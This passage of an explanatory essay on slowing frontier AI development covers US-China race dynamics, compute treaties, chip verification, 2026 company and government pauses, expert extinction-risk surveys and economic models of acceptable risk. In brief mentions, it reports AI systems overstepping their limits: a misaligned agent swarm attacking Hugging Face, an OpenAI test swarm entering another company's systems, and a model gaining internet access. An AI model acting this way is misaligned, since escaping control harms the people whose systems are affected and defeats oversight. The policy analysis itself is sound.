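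Verification can change the result if cheating has consequences. Suppose both countries promise to slow down, and B will start racing as soon as it catches A cheating. If A cheats, it gets 76.5 when B doesn't notice and 35 when B does. With these numbers, A does better by keeping its promise if B has more than a 70% chance of noticing.

A shared fear of losing control also changes the result. If racing is very dangerous, A prefers to slow down if B does too, because its payoff is 47.5 for slowing down and 45 for racing. But A still prefers to race if B races, so it should slow down only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will too. Inspections would help here by reassuring two countries that already want to stop.

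In the table, a catastrophe is no worse than missing out on the prize. If both governments counted it as a loss three times the size of the prize, each would slow down even in the moderate case, whatever the other did. So the race depends partly on how much weight leaders give to a disaster that would kill their own citizens as well as everyone else's. On Rodriguez and Cox's podcast, Kokotajlo pointed out that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owner, whereas its AI might. The leading country therefore has a selfish reason for restraint that it lacked in the nuclear arms race.

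Racing could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. A country that thought it was about to fall hopelessly behind might strike early.

China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it doesn't yet appear set on doing so. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. If that is right, much of the race is between American companies, and Washington could slow it without a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. He argues that Chinese developers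 build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

Companies have commercial reasons to race, but competition can sometimes reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The approach also works better for a practice that is easy to copy than for a long delay, which loses a company customers as well as recruits.

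### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to advanced AI development that could last for decades. Their draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems.

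The ceiling is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows. But a limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, in about two and a half years a training run at the ceiling could match one a hundred times larger today. The agreement therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. This ban is the hardest part to enforce because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the agreement relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

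Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction too high. They think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they see no political will to do so.

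### Finding the chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* would let AI improve under a shared ceiling instead of halting it, but it also depends on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would find them. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records would lead to many of the others. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Each government would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect.

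The remaining 1.5% of chips limits how long the deal can safely last. Plan A makes companies publish their research, so a secret project could copy every improvement in algorithms. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after a little over two years 1.5% of today's chips could do as much training as all of them can now. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on the plan's other rules holding back most progress in algorithms. If those rules failed, the two governments would have far less time.

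A secret project would find it hard to use ordinary computers instead of specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on phones and home computers would take 5–10% of all such devices in the world, which nobody could do in secret.

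Inspectors also have to know whether the chips in a licensed site are answering users' questions, which is allowed, or training a more powerful model, which may not be. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer questions, so one method is to limit how fast they can exchange it. If each rack of chips were limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending a one-terabyte update to a model would take more than a day. Cheats could get around the limit with training methods that exchange data less often, so inspectors would also record what goes in and out and rerun a random sample of the work to check the records.

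Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring equipment would initially cost under $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, so money is a minor obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to make the plan's threat to destroy new data centres less likely to start a war. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or both could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

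### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei opposes a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but he no longer thinks companies should go as fast as they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been useless because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

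His November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of development at the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says could grow over time.

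Even if each model could design and train its successor instantly, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Neither wait limits how much each generation improves on the last, so the law would also need a way to stop a single very large jump. Amodei would let the government block risky training.

His plan asks much less of China than the other two do. He wants the democracies to agree on a pace among themselves, keep restricting chip exports, and coordinate with China as far as they can verify its promises. This would be easier to start than a treaty, but it would slow the leaders only while they were comfortably ahead.

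### The case against slowing down

Delay would mean more deaths from disease if AI would otherwise bring the cures that Amodei expects. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a slowdown postponed such a cure by a year, its death toll would include everyone the disease killed in that year. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models under all three proposals, so the loss would be whatever better models could have added.

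The United States could also lose its lead if it paused alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but not against a wait of a few weeks or an agreement that includes China.

Companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves, which critics call regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. Amodei gives critics some support by saying that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers work on safety without losing their commercial advantage. A rule that keeps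 every company in its current position benefits the leader. The risk of capture is a reason to have legislators write the rules and outsiders enforce them, rather than a reason to have no rules.

Others want to go faster because they think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect a small lead to keep growing once AI automates AI research. The leader could then develop weapons and cyberattacks that disable its rivals' defences, and force everyone else to stop their AI programmes. On this view, a country that slows down for a few months could lose permanently.

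The doctrine assumes that the winners would control what they built. OpenAI couldn't keep a test swarm out of another company's systems in July 2026, so this assumption needs much better evidence than it has. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks a country could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, winning the race would bring less power than the doctrine assumes, though both countries could keep racing simply because they believe it would bring that much.

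### What companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that many people who build these systems are worried about how fast the technology is moving, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything. The appeal to government suggests that the signatories think no company can slow down alone.

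In September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, policymakers could not agree on a response. The leaders' public support is useful because each of these rivals can later quote it against the others, but none of them had to give anything up to offer it.

OpenAI has held back some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its trial-and-error training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, according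 to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These decisions show that a leading company can stop. But neither pause lasted more than two weeks, OpenAI alone decided when to start again, and it released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company willing to pause for two weeks may not be willing to pause for a year while a competitor passes it.

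*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the 14-day wait. Investors apparently didn't expect these measures to cost much, so the measures are weak evidence that the company would accept a costly delay.

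### What governments did in 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation.

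In December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company has to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. There is no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The deadlines don't require anyone to develop AI more slowly, but if the auditors get real access, they could give a future regulator the information it needs.

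The European Union has binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Companies have to take these powers seriously, but the powers cover the safety of models offered in Europe and don't control the pace of AI development worldwide.

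The United States and China have made only general promises to each other. In September the American government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that promise in a written statement after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

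The talks show that both leaders are willing to describe loss of control as a shared problem. But an unwritten promise gives inspectors nothing to check, and the military promise wouldn't slow AI development even if both sides kept it. In a commentary on an earlier summit in Beijing, Fudan University said such meetings are valuable more for continued dialogue and a shared understanding of basic limits than for immediate breakthroughs.

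### What a verified deal still lacks

No tested equipment can yet show what a rival's chips are doing without revealing the rival's secrets. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that engineers would need one to two years to get it ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey from Oxford, discusses the trade-off between transparency and security, since a spy might steal whatever an inspector can see. The survey considers verification potentially workable, but notes how hard it is to prove a negative. A government that opens every data centre it has declared may still be unable to prove that it has no others.

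The two governments would also need a way to make decisions together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but contains no decision procedures. Washington and Beijing would have to decide when an AI is safe enough to raise the ceiling, and what to do if they disagree. Without a rule for settling disagreements, the first dispute could end the deal even if neither side had cheated.

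Better monitoring wouldn't settle who should be ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. The American government is also divided. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the president's task force has to reconcile fiercely opposed factions in his Cabinet.

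Policy experts disagree about what the new dialogue should attempt. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange between technical experts, without arms-control negotiations. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on rapid AI progress. These aims are compatible at first, because engineers from both countries could test monitoring equipment before their governments agreed on a limit. If the engineers wait for a crisis to persuade their leaders to make a deal, the equipment may not be ready until a year or two after the deal that needs it.

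## How likely each outcome is judged to be, and what risk prosperity could justify

Slowing AI development delays whatever AI would bring, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely disaster is and how much the benefits are worth. Experts' estimates of the chance of disaster span almost the whole range from zero to 100%. Economists have calculated how much risk a given amount of prosperity would justify, and their answers range from under 2% to a third.

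### What AI researchers said in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The October 2023 survey asked them to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

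In answer to a separate question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Because the question also covered disempowerment, neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone.

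Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean estimate of 14.4% when the question set a limit of 100 years.

The effect was far larger for dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two dates should be close together because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents did not have a settled view of the subject.

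Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and repeated the complaint about distraction from present harms. Katja Grace, who has run the survey four times since 2016, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Her team compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. This eases the suspicion that only worried researchers answered, but it doesn't explain the 69-year gap between the survey's forecasts.

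The survey is now out of date. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of managing tasks such as building a payment-processing website by 2028, but coding agents have long been able to do this.

### Newer surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, so the fall from a third to 5% over the next ten years doesn't show that experts became less worried.

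Recent surveys give different impressions of how worried AI researchers are. In late 2025 a team at University College London reported on a survey for which it had approached more than 4,000 researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". A year later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported another survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Both could be right, since a researcher may think extinction far-fetched but want a slower pace because of jobs or cyberattacks. Opinion may also have changed after the attack on Hugging Face, which happened between the two surveys.

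Superforecasters have been much less worried than specialists. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their risk estimates were roughly a tenth of those given by experts on particular dangers. The superforecasters' estimates deserve less weight here than their strong record on other subjects would normally earn, because Todd found that they had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since predicting benchmark results and predicting extinction take different skills.

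*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three weaknesses of expert surveys: how questions are framed, how respondents are selected, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already heard. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tries to reduce these weaknesses by surveying the same people repeatedly. Researchers can then tell whether a change in the panel's average came from individuals changing their minds or from different people answering.

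### The numbers that individuals give

People in the industry call their personal estimate of the probability of doom "p(doom)". Most of the figures in the table come from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and the people who gave them did not all mean the same thing by "doom".

| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% | "Doom" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Over 95% | "Doom" |
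| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher | Over 80% | "Doom" |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | "Doom" |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
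| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Under 0.01% | "Doom" |

The decimals in Yampolskiy's estimate mean very little, because accounts of it differ. Axios reports 99.99%, which leaves a one in ten thousand chance of survival, while a third account gives 99%, which leaves one in a hundred.

Hubinger's estimate attracted attention in September 2026 because it was unusually specific. His warning, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays from the BBC, names both the outcome and the deadline. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano said in the same week that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible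 loss of control "in the very near term". These people have seen systems that the public hasn't. They also chose to work on AI safety, in most cases because they already thought the danger was serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people picked at random would be.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

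The least worried respondents knew the least about alignment research. MIRI's argument depends on instrumental convergence, but 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining such ideas clearly should come first. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and the safety researchers came largely from a single fellowship programme. Despite the disagreement over probabilities, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

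*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that AI optimists and pessimists interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast disagreed about existential risk mostly over causes and forecasts, and seldom over values or present facts. The paper used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, then compared the two sides.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects any breakthrough to spread too fast for one party to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require enormously complex software that never had a serious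 bug, even as the system rewrote itself, and that nobody could repair a failure afterwards.

Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be their real ones. But the finding is encouraging because evidence can change a forecast more easily than it can change a person's values, though it hasn't done so yet. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views worked through the question together for months, and their views barely converged.

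People new to the subject are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a physicist, put objections to him. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of extinction or disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%. Of those who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These averages are a poor guide to public opinion, because the audience had chosen to attend and the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But the change suggests that many people's estimates depend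 on which argument they heard last.

### Why these numbers are not measurements

Superintelligence has no record of past cases like the one insurers use to estimate the chance of a house fire. Hinton says that anyone who gives a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess". Carlsmith worked out his estimate step by step, and even that changed with his mood.

The outcome will do little to correct these guesses, because survival would be only weak evidence about the risk and extinction would leave no one to revise them. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, and humanity then survives. Survival was a little more likely if the risk was 5%, so that person should now favour the lower figure, but only by 54% to 46%.

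Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle nine-tenths of the human researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' closer agreement doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. Kauk thinks they are probably reproducing an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher figures, about 13% at the top of the price range against 7% at the bottom. Kauk raises the possibility that such models have more information about their own abilities, but the result doesn't show this.

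The estimates still give a rough idea of how worried informed people are. Many of these people, including some who sell AI, think the chance of extinction is far higher than the risks governments accept from an aeroplane or a nuclear power station. Decision-makers who go ahead without naming a number are still treating the risk as small enough to accept.

### What income alone could justify

Charles Jones turned the question round. Instead of asking how large the risk is, Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how large a risk would be worth taking for faster growth. The simplest version is a single gamble. With probability d everyone dies, and otherwise everyone becomes richer. A society should accept if

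(1 − d) × (value of life at the new income) ≥ (value of life at the present income)

so the largest risk worth taking is 1 minus the present value divided by the new one.

Applying this rule requires knowing how much better a richer life is. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life today is worth 6. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in economics, each doubling of income adds the same amount to that value. A year of life at ten times the income is then worth 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3, and the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

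Most people probably value extra money less than logarithmic utility implies once they have a lot of it. Economists use a number called curvature to measure how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises, and logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 2, each doubling of income adds half as much value as the doubling before it. If current income is set to 1, a year of life at income c is worth 7 − 1/c, so a tenfold rise in income takes that value from 6 to 6.9, and the largest acceptable risk falls to 13%.

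These are illustrations, not Jones's own results. The next table extends them to other cases.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income doubles | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Income rises tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Income rises fiftyfold | 39% | 14% | 8% |
| Income rises tenfold, but would have doubled without AI | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Remaining lifespan doubles, with no extra income | 50% | 50% | 50% |

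At a curvature of 2, a year of life would never be worth more than 7, even if income rose without limit, so no amount of money could justify a risk above one in seven. Jones's slides for Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, and that people who already live well would rather have more years to enjoy it.

Without advanced AI, people would probably still grow richer, only more slowly, so only the additional wealth from AI can count toward justifying the risk. That is why the fourth row is so much lower than the second.

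Jones's own calibration uses growth of 10% a year. SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow, explains a version of it in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* In this version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. People with logarithmic utility would run it for 40 years, accept a total extinction risk of about one in three, and become more than fifty times richer if they survived.

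Simple arithmetic reproduces that result if the value of life starts at 6. A year of growth at 10% adds about 0.1 to the value of life, whatever the income. A year of 1% extinction risk brings an expected loss of 1% of that value, which is 0.06 at first and rises as life gets better. Continuing is worthwhile until the gain and loss are equal, which happens after 40 years, when the value of life reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2%, the first year's expected loss is 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.1, so it's better never to start. This society would therefore go from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years to accepting none if the annual risk doubled from 1% to 2%. That sensitivity is troubling for policy because estimates of the risk are so uncertain.

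For curvatures of 2 or 3, Jones puts the largest acceptable risk at 2% or less. Amodei, Hubinger and Nanda have all given estimates at least five times that. On these assumptions, anyone who shares their estimates and isn't unusually tolerant of risk can't justify going ahead for the sake of income.

### Longer lives

Longer lives from better medicine would justify much more risk than higher incomes would. Extra income makes each year somewhat better, with diminishing returns, while each extra year of life is worth about as much as the last. Someone with 40 years left who could have 80 instead would therefore double the value of their remaining life. A 50% risk of losing everything would then be a fair bet, even with no rise in income and however quickly the returns to income diminish.

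Fifty per cent is too high if people care less about distant years. If they discount the future by 1% a year and face a 1% annual chance of dying, halving that chance raises the value of a life by a third, which makes the acceptable risk 25%. Jones reaches a similar figure if AI halves death rates, even with a curvature of 3. He explains that dying of cancer and being killed by AI are the same to the person who dies, so each person cares about their total risk of death.

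That reasoning holds only if advanced AI delivers cures that would not have come otherwise. Amodei expects AI to deliver the cures. It is less certain that they depend on more advanced AI, because existing models might provide some of them. The reasoning also treats everyone dying at once as no worse than the same people dying separately and leaving children behind, which many people would dispute.

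### Building it now or later

The calculation so far compares building advanced AI with never building it. Governments are more likely to face a choice between building it this decade and building it later, after some of the people it might have saved have died. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% today, and five years of safety research would lower it to 15%. If the world builds advanced AI now, someone alive today has an 80% chance of surviving the transition. If it waits, about 3.75% of people die in the meantime and the rest have an 85% chance, which gives 82% overall, so waiting is slightly better. If the research lowered the risk only to 18%, the overall chance would be 79% and waiting would be slightly worse. The two choices are equal if the research lowers the risk to about 17%.

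By this calculation, delay is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI by about half a percentage point a year or more. Researchers could easily achieve that if they used a pause well, but an idle pause would not. The example favors moving quickly, because it assumes that success would immediately save everyone who is dying and that nothing short of superintelligence would save any of them. It also counts only people who are alive now.

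### How much safety is worth buying

American economists and regulators often value a life at around $10 million, based on how much people pay, or ask to be paid, for small changes in their risk of death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which Jones points out is more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, removing it would justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. For comparison, he cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

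That sum is what it would be worth to remove the risk completely, and money may not be able to. Jones therefore adds a measure of effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where the value of life is measured in years of consumption. He takes deliberately low figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption. The result is about 1.8% of income. An effectiveness of 0.01 is very poor, since doubling the budget would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. Jones thinks it would be easy to justify a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion a year, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for it.

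None of this puts any value on future generations. The weak point is the $10 million figure, which comes from people's choices to accept small risks to themselves, such as those of a dangerous job. Applying it to the death of everyone at once is a large extrapolation, though it seems more likely to make the estimate too low than too high.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of scenarios. Everyone may die as soon as AI takes over, or much later, when a misaligned system acquires a new ability or some hidden danger becomes acute. In their analysis, a benevolent planner acting for humanity, with a realistic aversion to risk, would spend heavily to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would readily accept the risk only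 if extra consumption could raise wellbeing without limit, as it does under logarithmic utility, and even then would spend a good deal on safety.

Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they think they understate the case for spending. They also assume that even in the good scenario, people would give up control to an AI that looks after them. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake would count that as a loss and accept even less risk.

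### Who takes the risk, and for whom

Future generations would lose the most from extinction and have no part in the decision. Counting their interests lowers the acceptable risk if they would have become rich anyway, but not if AI is what makes them all ten times richer, because their gains then grow in step with their losses. For a tenfold rise in income at a curvature of 2, people alive today would accept a 13% risk. Suppose nine more generations follow, and all of them will have the higher income whether or not this generation gambles. Only the present generation then gains from a gamble that endangers all ten, so the acceptable risk falls to 1.3%. With a hundred generations, it is 0.13%.

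Some people instead conclude that the size of the future justifies risking extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. If the wellbeing of those machines counted the same way as people's, human extinction could seem acceptable. People can use this kind of calculation to justify almost anything if they are free to choose whose lives to count.

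The acceptable risk also depends on how income is divided. Suppose AI multiplies the income of a tenth of the population by ten and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Average income nearly doubles, but at a curvature of 2 the average value of life rises only from 6 to 6.09, so the acceptable risk is about 1.5%. Sharing the same total income equally would raise it to about 7%. A government that can't promise a citizens' dividend can therefore justify much less risk. Jones notes that an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer countries might reasonably accept more risk than the United States, though they also have the least claim on the profits.

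Risk tolerance also differs between individuals, and the people building AI may have an unusually high tolerance. SIEPR quotes Jones's concern that entrepreneurs who are comfortable with risk "may be more willing to take these gambles" than the average person. A founder with logarithmic utility and a customer with a utility curvature of 3 could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to proceed. Jones adds in his slides that AI companies do not take account of the risks they create for the rest of us.

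Jacob Coxon made the same charge more bluntly when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Some of his former colleagues would answer that rivals would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. That might excuse one company's decision, but it doesn't show that anyone has given the industry as a whole permission to take the risk.

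Patients sometimes accept operations at worse odds than these, but surgeons must ask them first. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security specialists, supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI.

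Polls don't amount to consent, and they can't be expected to settle a question on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Giving every person on Earth a veto wouldn't work either, because somebody would object to any policy, including a halt that left people to die of curable diseases. Legislatures decide such matters for other dangerous technologies, after a public argument about who gains and who bears the risk. A handful of companies have so far made most of the decision about advanced AI themselves, and people outside the countries where those companies operate have had no vote on it.
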